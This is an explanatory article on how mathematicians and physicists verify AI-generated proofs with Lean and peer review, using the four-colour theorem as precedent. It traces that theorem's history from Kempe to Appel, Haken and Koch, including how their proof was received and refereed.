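# Human verification of AI-generated proofs and theoretical physics results, with the four-colour theorem as precedent

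## What counts as a proof, and what a human endorses

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must hold in every case it covers. For most of history, people found these arguments, wrote them in prose, and gave them to other people to read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Part of their argument was a computer calculation too long for anyone to redo by hand. Computers' share of the work has since grown a great deal. In the autumn of 2026 the AI company OpenAI, and a mathematician at its rival Anthropic, announced proofs of several famous open problems in which an AI model had found much or all of the argument. Some of those proofs run to millions of lines.

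Mathematicians and physicists have generally not treated such results as established until named people publicly vouched for them. This human endorsement can mean different things. The endorser may have read the argument and found no mistake, or may have confirmed only that a program ran correctly or that the theorem stated at the top of the file is the famous one. Telling these apart requires some idea of what a proof looks like in practice and what its readers normally do with it.

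### Informal and formal proof

The sum of two even numbers is even. Anyone can try a few pairs and see the pattern, but, as The Indian Express pointed out in an October 2026 article on AI and mathematics, a proof has to explain why the pattern never fails. Here is one:

> Let a and b be even. Then a = 2r and b = 2s for some whole numbers r and s, so a + b = 2r + 2s = 2(r + s), which is even.

This is an informal proof, written in ordinary mathematical prose to convince an expert reader. The writer deliberately leaves out whatever a competent reader will supply. The proof above doesn't explain why 2r + 2s equals 2(r + s), or what a whole number is. In a research paper the gaps are much wider, and a phrase like "by a standard argument" can stand for pages of work.

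A formal proof has no such gaps. Its author writes it in a formal language, so that software can check every step mechanically. Software for writing and checking formal proofs goes by the name of proof assistant, and the one behind the big AI results of late 2026 is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its users share a library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib. In Lean, the theorem about even numbers can look like this:

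```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  use r + s
  rw [hr, hs]
  ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that if natural numbers a and b are both even, then a + b is even. The rest is the proof, which uses the same approach as an example in an introduction to Lean by ZIB (2024), a Berlin research institute. Mathlib defines n as even if n = r + r for some r. So the two `obtain` lines extract numbers r and s with a = r + r and b = s + s, and `use r + s` gives the number whose double should be a + b. Then `rw` substitutes, and `ring` finishes the algebra.

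The textbook *Mathematics in Lean* explains that Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of a category that data can belong to, and a proof as an expression of that type. A small part of Lean, the kernel, can therefore check a proof by checking that the expression has the right type. The textbook also shows how easy it is to write a statement without proving it. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line or two, with the word `sorry` in place of the proof.

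Formal proof takes a lot of labour and produces very long proofs. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human one is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn estimates that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes several days and possibly weeks, even when the library already has every concept it needs. AI has cut the labour much more than the length. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and the result was 13 million lines long.

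### What a referee checks

When a mathematician submits a paper, the journal asks one or more experts to referee it. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician who has edited the journal *Experimental Mathematics*, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that a journal judges two separate things, whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting.

Referees usually judge correctness by reading through the main line of the argument and slowing down wherever a mistake seems likely. They seldom re-prove the theorems a paper cites, and they rarely rerun its code. No researcher can personally verify everything that new work rests on, as the Simons Foundation article says, so people rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A referee's approval therefore means that a competent person looked hard and found no error, which is good evidence that the paper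 is correct but not a guarantee.

Mathematicians can quickly reject a bad short proof by reading it. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the most decorated mathematicians alive at the time, presented a five-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof relied on a function he had described in another, unpublished paper. According to Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof*, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged it a day later to be "incorrect, or at best far from complete".

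Referees can struggle to check long or very specialised proofs. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the tightest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculation, and after years of work the referees at *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify the whole. In 2020, according to Spektrum, nobody else knew Peter Scholze's area well enough to make sure that his argument was right. Both men turned to proof assistants before AI models could write research mathematics. The volume of AI proofs has since made this problem with refereeing far worse.

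### Three uses of machines

A headline saying that a computer proved a theorem could refer to any of three activities, and the reasons for trust differ in each.

In a computer-assisted proof, people design the argument and write a program that carries out some of its steps, usually a large case check. In the proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, the authors argue in prose that a finite list of cases covers every possibility, and the program checks each one. A sceptic can doubt the program, which may contain a bug, or the prose argument that the list is complete.

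A proof assistant, used as a checker, tests whether each step of a finished formal proof follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on whether a person, a program or an AI model wrote the proof, or on whether the theorem is new or old. The four-colour theorem got its formal proof in 2005, 29 years after the original proof, as MadMode's personal blog post *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes.

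An AI-generated proof is one whose argument an AI model mainly found or wrote. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes AI models as fuzzy and statistical, and Lean's proof checker as an older, hyper-literal style of computation. The way a model produces text does not guarantee that the next step is valid, however fluent it looks. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts, and three were removed the next day because a sign error in one had invalidated material that two others depended on. A formal check catches this kind of error, but The Indian Express reported that only 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts had a main result formalised in Lean.

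People combine these uses. Hales used a program for the calculations and later a proof assistant for the whole argument. In the Fermat project, Claude wrote the formal proof, but the mathematics was a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's existing proof rather than a new argument. For the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the argument together with Claude and relied on Lean to check it.

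The comparison with 1976 is therefore likely to be imperfect. Appel and Haken could not go through every case by hand, but they had designed the case check and could explain why it was enough. Alpöge, however, lacks part of the reasoning himself. He acknowledged in a footnote to his announcement that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

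### How a physics derivation differs

A page of theoretical physics can look just like a page of mathematics, with long chains of equations, but the two fields have different standards. A pendulum illustrates the difference.

To find how long a pendulum of length L takes to swing back and forth, a physicist usually replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, which is nearly right for small swings. This gives the textbook formula T = 2π√(L/g), where g is the strength of gravity. The formula is strictly false for real pendulums. It is off by about 1.7 per cent for a swing of 30 degrees to either side, and whether that matters depends on how the result will be used. A derivation of this kind is good within a range, and part of the physicist's skill is knowing that range.

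Suppose someone proposes a better formula for the period of a pendulum with wide swings. The obvious test is whether it reduces to the small-swing formula as the swing shrinks. The correct formula multiplies the small-swing period by 1 + θ²/16 plus smaller terms, where θ is the largest angle in radians, and it passes. A wrong formula with a minus sign in front of θ²/16 would also pass. Tests against known limits are excellent for catching mistakes, but a result can pass all of them and still be wrong everywhere else.

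Physicists also build on foundations that nobody has proved. The standard example is Yang–Mills theory, the framework for three of the four known forces. In his blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, quotes Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's description of the prize problem on the theory, in which they wrote that they knew of no non-trivial relativistic field theory in four dimensions that satisfied any reasonable set of axioms. Physicists still had good reason to use the theory, because its predictions match experiment to what Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* calls a staggering degree of accuracy. The journalist Choi Jun-seok writes in *양-밀스 방정식이 뭐기에?* ("What are the Yang–Mills equations?") that numerical calculations strongly support the "mass gap", the claim that the theory predicts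 no massless particles, but that no rigorous proof exists.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced what it claims is a proof in the mathematician's sense, with no simplifying approximations, that Yang–Mills theory exists. Witten told Mint that the result was a very important milestone but was unlikely to change how physicists work. The two remarks are reasonably consistent, since physicists' confidence in the theory never rested on a proof that it exists.

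### Four things a person may endorse

Someone who endorses a result may be vouching for any of these:

1. The statement is the right one.
2. The argument is valid.
3. The checking was sound.
4. The result is new and worth having.

Endorsing the statement means confirming that the theorem someone proved is the one people wanted. For a formal proof, this requires a faithful statement, one that means the same in Lean as the mathematical claim does in words. Lean cannot check this because it has only the formal version. If somebody redefined `Even` in the example above so that every number counted as even, the top line would look the same and Lean would accept a proof of it, but the theorem would be empty. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who claim to have verified a theorem, warns about overridden definitions and about complicated statements that are labelled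 as the Riemann hypothesis but mean something else.

The remedy is for people to write and check the statement in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported on a project that gave Mathlib a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. For the Yang–Mills problem, however, Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence that the official problem description expressly rules out. If he is right, the claim to have solved that part of the problem fails even if every line of the Lean code is correct.

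People accept an argument as valid either by following it or by relying on a machine check, and with the AI results of 2026 they mostly rely on the machine. The five physicists who assessed the Yang–Mills proof said they were satisfied with it, but said of its 1,147 pages of prose that "we do not claim to fully understand" them. Endorsers should also say which argument they are endorsing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does reflect a solution, which supports the theorem, but the argument in the paper still needs its own check. Judging a physics derivation valid also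 requires judging that each approximation is good enough where the author uses it.

Vouching for the checking is a more modest task. Under the Lean community guidelines, a reviewer checks that the project compiles without errors, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A leftover `sorry` shows up as an extra axiom, so the axiom check also exposes unfinished proofs. For the Riemann hypothesis, two Lean organisations vouched for more than the checking, certifying "both the statement and the proof" as correct in a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

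None of this shows whether a theorem is new or important. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, as Kontorovich says, but that isn't worth publishing in a journal. In Anthropic's account of an earlier number theory result by Claude, two of the company's mathematicians studied how the result related to previous work, while Claude and another employee produced the Lean formalisation. A result can also be correct and famous but so far of little use to other mathematicians. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the Navier–Stokes paper could advance the field after serious rewriting, but that for now it doesn't teach much.

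Most of the argument about machine proofs turns on five cases. For the three from 2026, the dates are those of the announcements.

| Case | Date | Length | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | Two papers plus a computer case check | Referees; proof assistant in 2005 |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | Hundreds of pages plus computer calculations; formal proof of about 500,000 lines | Referees, who could not certify the whole; later a proof assistant |
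| Navier–Stokes | 8 September 2026 | 166 pages plus a Lean proof | Lean; experts still working through the paper |
| Yang–Mills (existence only) | 26 October 2026 | 1,147 pages, unreleased in mid-November; about 1 million lines of Lean | Lean; five physicists compared the formal statement with the problem |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November 2026 | About 17 million lines of Lean | Lean's kernel and independent checkers; Lean and Mathlib experts checked the statement |

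## How the four-colour theorem was proved with a computer

Of these five cases, the four-colour theorem has the clearest division of labour between people and machine. Mathematicians worked out the strategy on paper, starting in 1879, and a patient reader can follow every idea in it. In the finished proof, the computer only repeated a routine test on well over a thousand pieces of map.

### From maps to triangulations

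In 1852 Francis Guthrie, a former student of the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, was colouring a map of the counties of England and found that he needed only four colours to make neighbouring counties different. He asked whether four are enough for every map. Countries count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border. If meeting at a point were enough, a map divided like a pie would need a different colour for every slice. Each country must also be in one piece, because with detached territories it's easy to draw five countries that all border one another.

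De Morgan proved that five countries, each in one piece, can never all border one another. According to Appel and Haken, who described their proof in *Scientific American* in 1977, many amateurs rediscovered this fact and thought they had proved the theorem. It doesn't prove the theorem, because a map can need a given number of colours without containing that many countries that all border one another. For example, if a ring of five countries surrounds a sixth, the ring needs three colours because five is odd, and the country in the middle needs a fourth, yet no four of the six countries all border one another.

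Mathematicians usually replace the map with a graph. They mark a point, or vertex, in each country and draw a line, or edge, between the points of neighbouring countries, which they can always do without any edges crossing. A graph drawn without crossings is called a plane graph. Thomas's *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* states the theorem as the claim that every plane graph has a 4-colouring, meaning that each vertex gets one of four colours and the two ends of every edge get different ones. If a region has more than three sides, mathematicians can add edges until every region is a triangle. Any 4-colouring of the resulting graph, called a triangulation, also works for the original, so it is enough to prove the theorem for triangulations.

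The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that end at it. In any triangulation the degrees obey a strict rule, which the whole proof depends on. Let V, E and F be the numbers of vertices, edges and triangles, counting the outside region as a triangle too. Euler's formula gives V − E + F = 2. Each triangle has three edges and each edge borders two triangles, so 3F = 2E. Putting these together gives 2E = 6V − 12. The degrees add up to 2E, because every edge has two ends. Therefore

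> sum of (6 − degree) over all vertices = 6V − 2E = 6V − (6V − 12) = 12.

Only vertices of degree 5 or less contribute a positive amount to this sum. The total is positive, so every triangulation has at least one such vertex.

### Kempe's proof and its error

Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, published a proof in 1879. He argued by contradiction, supposing that some triangulations need five colours and considering one with as few vertices as possible, so that every graph with fewer vertices has a 4-colouring. He removed a vertex v of degree 5 or less, coloured the rest of the graph with four colours, then put v back and tried to colour it. If v has at most three neighbours, their colours leave at least one of the four free for v. This contradicts the assumption that the graph needs five.

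Kempe used two-colour chains for vertices with more neighbours. The red–green chain of a red vertex contains every vertex that one can reach from it by stepping only on red and green vertices. Swapping red and green throughout the chain keeps the colouring valid, because every adjacent vertex outside the chain is blue or yellow.

The proof is correct for the case where v has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. If the red neighbour's red–green chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping the colours along that chain turns the red neighbour green, so v can be red. If the chain reaches the green neighbour, it forms a closed loop with v that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue neighbour's blue–yellow chain can't cross this loop, so swapping the colours along that chain turns the blue neighbour yellow and leaves the yellow neighbour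 unchanged, and v can be blue.

When v has five neighbours, one colour can appear twice among them. Suppose the neighbours are, in order, blue, red, green, yellow and red. If the blue neighbour's blue–green chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, or its blue–yellow chain doesn't reach the yellow one, a single swap frees blue as before. Otherwise, each chain forms a loop through v. The blue–green loop separates the red neighbour between blue and green from the yellow neighbour, so a red–yellow swap can turn that red neighbour yellow without changing the yellow one. The blue–yellow loop likewise separates the other red neighbour from the green neighbour, so a red–green swap can turn it green without changing the green one. Kempe made both swaps, which left v with no red neighbour, and coloured v red.

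Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. Each swap is safe alone, but making both may not be. Both loops contain blue vertices, so they can cross, and then the areas they surround are no longer separate. A yellow vertex and a green vertex that are neighbours can then both turn red, as Monroe and Nguyen point out in their course notes, *Four Color Problem*. Making one swap after the other doesn't help, because the first may break the loop that made the second safe.

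Heawood's refutation left the theorem itself open, and he used part of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours always suffice. His correction came 11 years after Kempe's proof, although the problem was well known and the proof had appeared in the *American Journal of Mathematics*, whose founder, J. J. Sylvester, had asked Kempe for the paper. Peter Guthrie Tait published another proof in 1880, and Thomas reports that Julius Petersen pointed out a gap in it in 1891, also 11 years later. Both proofs were short enough for anyone in the field to read. Kempe's error was hard to see because each of the two swaps looks correct when checked separately.

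### Unavoidable sets and discharging

A two-part plan survived from Kempe's proof. The first part is to find an unavoidable set, a list of map fragments (called configurations) of which any smallest counterexample must contain at least one. The second is to show that each configuration on the list is reducible, meaning that it can't occur in a smallest counterexample. A smallest counterexample would then have to contain a configuration that it can't contain, so no counterexample exists and the theorem is true.

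Kempe's unavoidable set consisted of vertices of degree 5 or less, and his proof failed only for degree 5. In 1904 Paul Wernicke, a doctoral student in Göttingen, replaced that case with two larger configurations. He proved that a triangulation with no vertex of degree below 5 must contain either two neighbouring vertices of degree 5 or a vertex of degree 5 next to one of degree 6. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, derives Wernicke's result by discharging, a later method that the four-colour proof uses on a much larger scale.

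Each vertex gets a charge of 6 minus its degree. The total charge is 12, by the calculation above. Suppose that Wernicke was wrong, and that in some triangulation no vertex of degree 5 touches a vertex of degree 5 or 6. Every neighbour of a degree-5 vertex then has degree 7 or more. Each vertex of degree 5 now sends 1/5 of a unit of charge to each of its five neighbours.

| Degree | Charge before | Change | Charge after |
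|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | gives away 5 × 1/5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | none, as it has no neighbour of degree 5 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | receives at most 3 × 1/5 | at most −2/5 |
| k, where k is 8 or more | 6 − k | receives at most k × 1/5 | at most 6 − 4k/5, which is negative |

Because the faces are triangles, the seven neighbours of a degree-7 vertex form a ring in which each one touches the next. No two vertices of degree 5 may touch, so at most three of these neighbours can have degree 5. For degree 8 and above, the charge stays negative even if every neighbour contributes.

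After the transfers, no vertex has positive charge, so the total can't be positive. But moving charge doesn't change the total, which is still 12. This contradiction proves that Wernicke's two pairs form an unavoidable set.

The method can also generate such sets. One can choose any rule for moving charge and list every local arrangement in which a vertex could still end up positive. A suitable rule gives a finite list, because it depends only on a vertex's surroundings. Since the total charge is always 12, every triangulation contains an arrangement on the list. Appel and Haken point out that moving no charge at all gives Kempe's set. Nobody could show that Wernicke's pairs were reducible, so his set did not prove the theorem, but better rules could produce other sets.

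### Reducibility and the Birkhoff diamond

To show that a configuration is reducible, mathematicians assume that a smallest counterexample contains it, then remove it. The remaining graph is smaller, so it has a 4-colouring. They then show that, whatever this colouring is, some series of chain swaps makes it possible to extend the colouring to the configuration. The counterexample would then have a 4-colouring, which is a contradiction, so no smallest counterexample can contain the configuration.

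In 1913 George Birkhoff did this for a configuration of four vertices of degree 5, now known as the Birkhoff diamond. The four vertices, A, B, C and D, form two triangles, ABC and BCD, which share the side BC. Six other vertices surround them in a ring.

| Vertex | Neighbours in the diamond | Neighbours in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | A, C, D | 3, 4 |
| C | A, B, D | 6, 1 |
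| D | B, C | 4, 5, 6 |

There are 31 ways to colour the ring, if colourings that differ only by renaming the colours count as the same. For 16 of them, the diamond can be coloured without changing the ring. For example, if vertices 1 to 6 are red, green, red, blue, red and green, then A and D can be yellow, B green and C blue.

The other 15 need swaps. Suppose the ring is coloured green, blue, red, blue, red, yellow. A touches green, blue and red, so it must be yellow. B touches red, blue and the yellow A, so it must be green. D touches blue, red and yellow, so it must also be green, but B and D are neighbours and can't share a colour.

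Which swaps are available depends on how chains run through the rest of the graph, and that could look like anything. The proof therefore has to cover every possibility. Here it is enough to look at the red–green chains of ring vertices 1, 3 and 5. Either one of these vertices has a chain that misses the other two, or a single chain contains all three. In the latter case the chain cuts vertex 2 off from vertices 4 and 6, so one can swap blue and yellow at vertex 2 without affecting them. A single swap is enough every time (r, b, g and y stand for the colours):

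| Situation | Swap | Ring afterwards, 1 to 6 | A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chain of 1 misses 3 and 5 | red–green at 1 | r b r b r y | g y b g |
| The chain of 3 misses 1 and 5 | red–green at 3 | g b g b r y | r y b g |
| The chain of 5 misses 1 and 3 | red–green at 5 | g b r b g y | y g b r |
| One chain contains 1, 3 and 5 | blue–yellow at 2 | g y r b r y | b y r g |

Similar arguments cover the remaining 14 colourings, some of which need several swaps in a row. After each swap, the possible chains are worked out again for the new colouring, which avoids Kempe's mistake.

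A configuration is D-reducible if every ring colouring works out like this. If some colourings do not, one can replace the configuration with something smaller, instead of just removing it, and colour the resulting graph. The replacement rules out some ring colourings, so only the others need checking. If this method works, the configuration is C-reducible. Appel and Haken used both methods, but C-reducibility is not essential. In *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, Steinberger (2009) proved the theorem with 2,822 configurations that are all D-reducible.

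### Why the proof needed a computer

The steps are simple, and a person can do the Birkhoff diamond in an afternoon, but the work grows quickly with the size of the ring. A ring with an even number n of vertices has 3ⁿ + 3 colourings in four colours, which is 4,782,972 for n = 14. These come in groups of 24 that differ only in the names of the colours, except for the pattern that alternates two colours, which has 12 versions. The number of essentially different colourings is therefore (4,782,972 − 12)/24 + 1 = 199,291. For a ring of 18 vertices, it is more than 16 million.

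Appel and Haken found that computer time roughly quadrupled with each extra ring vertex. They estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations.

Choosing configurations more cleverly also could not avoid large rings. Edward Moore of the University of Wisconsin constructed a map in which the smallest reducible configuration had a ring of 12. Every unavoidable set of reducible configurations must contain one that occurs in Moore's map, so it must include at least one with a ring of 12 or more. A ring of 12 has 22,144 essentially different colourings, so any proof by this method would be too long for people to check entirely by hand. A completely different proof might still be short, but nobody has found one.

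### Heesch's programme

For most of the early 20th century, mathematicians collected reducible configurations and unavoidable sets separately. They used both to show that any counterexample would have to be large, and by 1950 they knew that four colours are enough for every map with up to 35 countries. Heinrich Heesch, a German mathematician who had started on the problem in the mid-1930s, was apparently the first since Kempe to say publicly that one should look for an unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations.

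Wolfgang Haken heard Heinrich Heesch lecture on the four-colour problem as a student in Kiel in 1948. As Haken remembered it, Heesch spoke of perhaps ten thousand cases, of which he had checked five hundred at about one a day. At that rate the rest would have taken him another 26 years. Heesch also developed discharging into a general method, which he published in 1969, and learned to judge by looking whether a configuration was reducible, with at least 80 per cent accuracy.

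In the mid-1960s Karl Dürre, a mathematics graduate working as a schoolteacher, wrote a program for Heesch that tested configurations for D-reducibility. By November 1965 it had confirmed that the Birkhoff diamond was D-reducible. Any configuration that passed the test was proved reducible, but one that failed was shown only not to be D-reducible and might still be reducible by another method. On the computer in Hanover, a typical configuration with a ring of size 12 took six hours, and some with rings of size 13 took as long as 61 hours. Heesch and Dürre estimated that the full ten thousand cases would take up to 50,000 hours. They later moved the work to a much faster machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, where they confirmed more than a thousand D-reducible configurations.

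Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven, had shown that the theorem would follow if he could find a single D-reducible configuration with certain properties. On 30 September 1971 he found a candidate with a ring of 14, and Heesch recognised it from his list of known D-reducible configurations. Shimamoto still wanted the test run again. Rumours of a proof were already spreading when, after 26 hours, the computer showed that the configuration was not D-reducible. The supposed proof had relied on a wrong entry in Heesch's list, and the error was found only because the calculation was repeated.

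### What Appel, Haken and Koch did

By then Haken was at the University of Illinois and had been exchanging results with Heesch for several years. A discharging experiment that Heesch sent him in 1970 left about 8,900 configurations to deal with, some with rings of size 18. Checking even a thousand configurations with rings that size would have taken over 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, on a fast computer.

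Haken decided that the weak point was the discharging. Other researchers were collecting reducible configurations in the hope that they would eventually form an unavoidable set. He wanted to construct the unavoidable set first, from configurations that were likely to be reducible, and test them later. To judge which were likely, he could use three easily recognised features that Heesch had noticed were absent from every known reducible configuration. Nobody had proved that these features rule out reducibility, but they were only needed to guide the search, since every configuration in the final set would have to pass the full test.

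Kenneth Appel, an experienced programmer in Haken's department, offered to take on the computing, and he and Haken began in 1972. For the first three years they used the computer mainly for discharging. They ran a program that moved charge around, studied the configurations it produced, changed the procedure and ran it again. By 1975 the program was combining the tricks they had built into it in ways they no longer predicted, and they thought the results were often "much cleverer than those we would have tried".

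The program's discharging did not go into the proof, which weakens the comparison with AI models that now contribute ideas. Late in 1975 Appel and Haken found that the discharging procedure needed structural changes, because charge kept getting stuck behind barriers of degree-6 vertices and had to be able to jump over them. Rewriting the program would have been a huge job, so they dropped it and did the final discharging by hand, keeping only what they had learned from watching the program.

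The computer did the reducibility tests in the final proof. John Koch, a graduate student, devised an efficient test for rings of 11, and Appel extended it to rings of 12, 13 and 14. They wrote the programs in assembly language, in which a programmer specifies the processor's instructions almost one by one. According to a UNH Magazine article on Appel, one of their machines was an IBM 360 with 64K of memory that the university had bought for its administrators.

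From January to June 1976, the two halves of the work went on at the same time. Haken and Appel, with help from Haken's daughter Dorothea, went through the ways a vertex could keep a positive charge, and in each case looked for a reducible configuration nearby. If the computer couldn't confirm one, they changed the discharging rules at that spot so that the charge went elsewhere. If the program had not proved a configuration reducible within 90 minutes on one IBM model, or 30 minutes on a faster one, they dropped it and looked for a substitute.

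The method could tolerate many setbacks because almost any single configuration could be replaced. This reassured Haken when Appel's daughter Laurel read 700 pages of their working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and repairing the rest took five days. On 22 July 1976, Appel and Haken told their colleagues about the proof and sent preprints to the specialists.

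By the end they had analysed about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, and the machines had tested more than 2,000 configurations in 1,200 hours on three computers. Not all of this went into the proof, and accounts of the proof disagree about how many configurations it has. Part of the reason is that the set shrank between versions:

| Version | Configurations in the unavoidable set |
|---|---|
| Preprint, July 1976 | 1,936 |
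| Published papers, *Illinois Journal of Mathematics*, 1977 | 1,482 |
| Later reduction by Appel and Haken | 1,405 |

These are Wilson's figures, and Appel and Haken's article also gives 1,482 for the final proof. The preprint listed some configurations twice, and others contained a smaller one that was also on the list. The larger one could safely be left out because any graph that contains it also contains the smaller one. Some later accounts, such as *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids and other combinatorial problems* (2020), give 1,476 without tying the number to a particular version. Appel and Haken were not interested in finding the smallest possible set. Appel pointed out that it makes no sense to replace twelve configurations that take five minutes with one that takes two hours.

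Wilson gives the number of discharging rules as 487. Appel and Haken write of "some 500 modifications" to their first procedure, which is probably the same count, rounded. Monroe and Nguyen's figure of "over 300" is vaguer and looks less reliable.

The published proof has two parts. Part I, by Appel and Haken, sets out the discharging in 62 pages. Part II, written with Koch, is 77 pages long. It draws every configuration in the set, none with a ring larger than 14, and discusses the reducibility proofs. Another 461 pages of supporting detail came on microfiche. Appel and Haken thought a reader could check the discharging by hand in a couple of months. Checking the reducibility of the 1,482 configurations would require a computer.

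## How the four-colour proof was received and checked

### First reactions

In August 1976, a few weeks after the announcement, Haken presented the proof to a packed lecture hall at the University of Toronto. Donald Albers, who reported on the meeting, expected a great ovation, but the audience applauded only politely. Wilson recounts that Albers heard one mathematician after another say they were uneasy about a proof that needed more than 1,000 hours of computer time for some 100,000 cases. They often suggested that the printouts might contain an error, and Albers wondered whether they were hoping for one.

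Ellen Gethner of the University of Colorado, Denver, says in Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) that one worry was whether a surge of electricity could have made the computer miss the one configuration that would have invalidated the proof. Running the program again largely addresses that worry, since a random fault is unlikely to happen twice in the same place. But it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the program, which would produce the same wrong answer every time. Ted Swart, who had also been working on the problem, thought people were more likely than computers to make mistakes in a long routine check, because they get tired and their attention wanders.

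Other critics would have been unhappy even with a proof they were certain was correct. Ian Stewart, a mathematician and popular writer, complained that the proof didn't explain why the theorem is true. It shows that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists by producing one, which he thought looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Paul Halmos said the proof had taught mathematicians nothing. Appel agreed that a clean and elegant proof would have been nicer. This kind of complaint could not be answered by checking the proof, and it has outlasted all the others.

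A few people were openly hostile. The head of one mathematics department wouldn't let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that they had settled the problem by "totally inappropriate means", so no first-rate mathematician would now bother to look for a decent proof. In the University of Illinois' *Color Controversy* (2009), Haken said that a professor at a New York college kept his students away in 1981 for fear of their minds "being contaminated". Appel and Haken noticed in 1977 that the dismay was greatest among mathematicians who hadn't followed the work leading up to the proof.

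The specialists were persuaded sooner. Bill Tutte, one of the leading graph theorists of the time, had written two years earlier that anyone trying this approach was a real optimist. When he heard the news, he wrote a verse comparing Haken to the slayer of a sea monster. Wilson thinks Tutte's support did much to reassure people. It came too soon to be based on a full check of the details, so he was presumably vouching for the method and the people who had used it.

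### What the referees checked

Appel and Haken sent the proof to the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics*, which their university published, partly because they wanted to suggest the referees. They asked for the two people most likely to find a mistake, and the editor agreed.

Frank Allaire of the University of Waterloo checked the reducibility part. He was a rival who had expected to finish his own proof within months, and Haken considered Allaire's methods for testing configurations much better than his own team's. Allaire could therefore compare the computer's results with independent computations instead of reading Appel and Koch's programs line by line. This is a strong check, because two people who write separate programs are unlikely to make the same mistake about the same configuration. Wilson doesn't say how many of the 1,482 configurations Allaire recomputed. Allaire and Swart had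 compiled a list of reducible configurations, but it stopped at rings of 10, while the proof uses rings of up to 14.

Jean Mayer refereed the discharging part, which Appel and Haken had done by hand. Appel was on sabbatical in France, and he and Mayer went through the argument step by step in Montpellier, with Appel answering questions as they came up. Few papers are refereed so carefully. But a referee working beside the author may accept spoken explanations that are missing from the text, which is all other readers have.

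Readers of the journal had less information than Mayer did. Much of the case-by-case detail was on microfiche, sheets of film with miniature pages that have to be read through a magnifying machine. Anyone could in principle go through it, but as far as the people who later re-proved the theorem knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part done by hand.

Haken's own confidence came from how easily he and Appel could replace a bad configuration, and Wilson writes that they effectively had many thousands of proofs rather than one. This is a good reason to believe the theorem, since a single error could hardly invalidate the whole argument, but a weaker reason to believe the published proof, which may still contain errors even if Appel and Haken could easily fix them.

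### Schmidt's error and the corrected book

For his thesis, Ulrich Schmidt, an engineering student at the technical university in Aachen, checked about 40 per cent of the unavoidability part of the published proof and found a real mistake in the discharging. Haken took two weeks to correct it, longer than the repairs that followed Laurel Appel's reading in 1976 had taken. The University of Illinois Library's 2018 record of the work dates the thesis, *Überprüfung des Beweises für den Vierfarbensatz* ("Checking the proof of the four-colour theorem"), to 1982.

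By then there were rumours that the proof contained a major error. Wilson thinks they probably came from Schmidt's finding and a drawing error in one configuration, and says that nobody has ever found a significant error beyond these. The rumours were wrong but understandable, because Schmidt, a student, had read less than half of the hand-made argument and found a mistake that took two weeks to correct, and hardly anyone could say from their own reading that the rest was sound.

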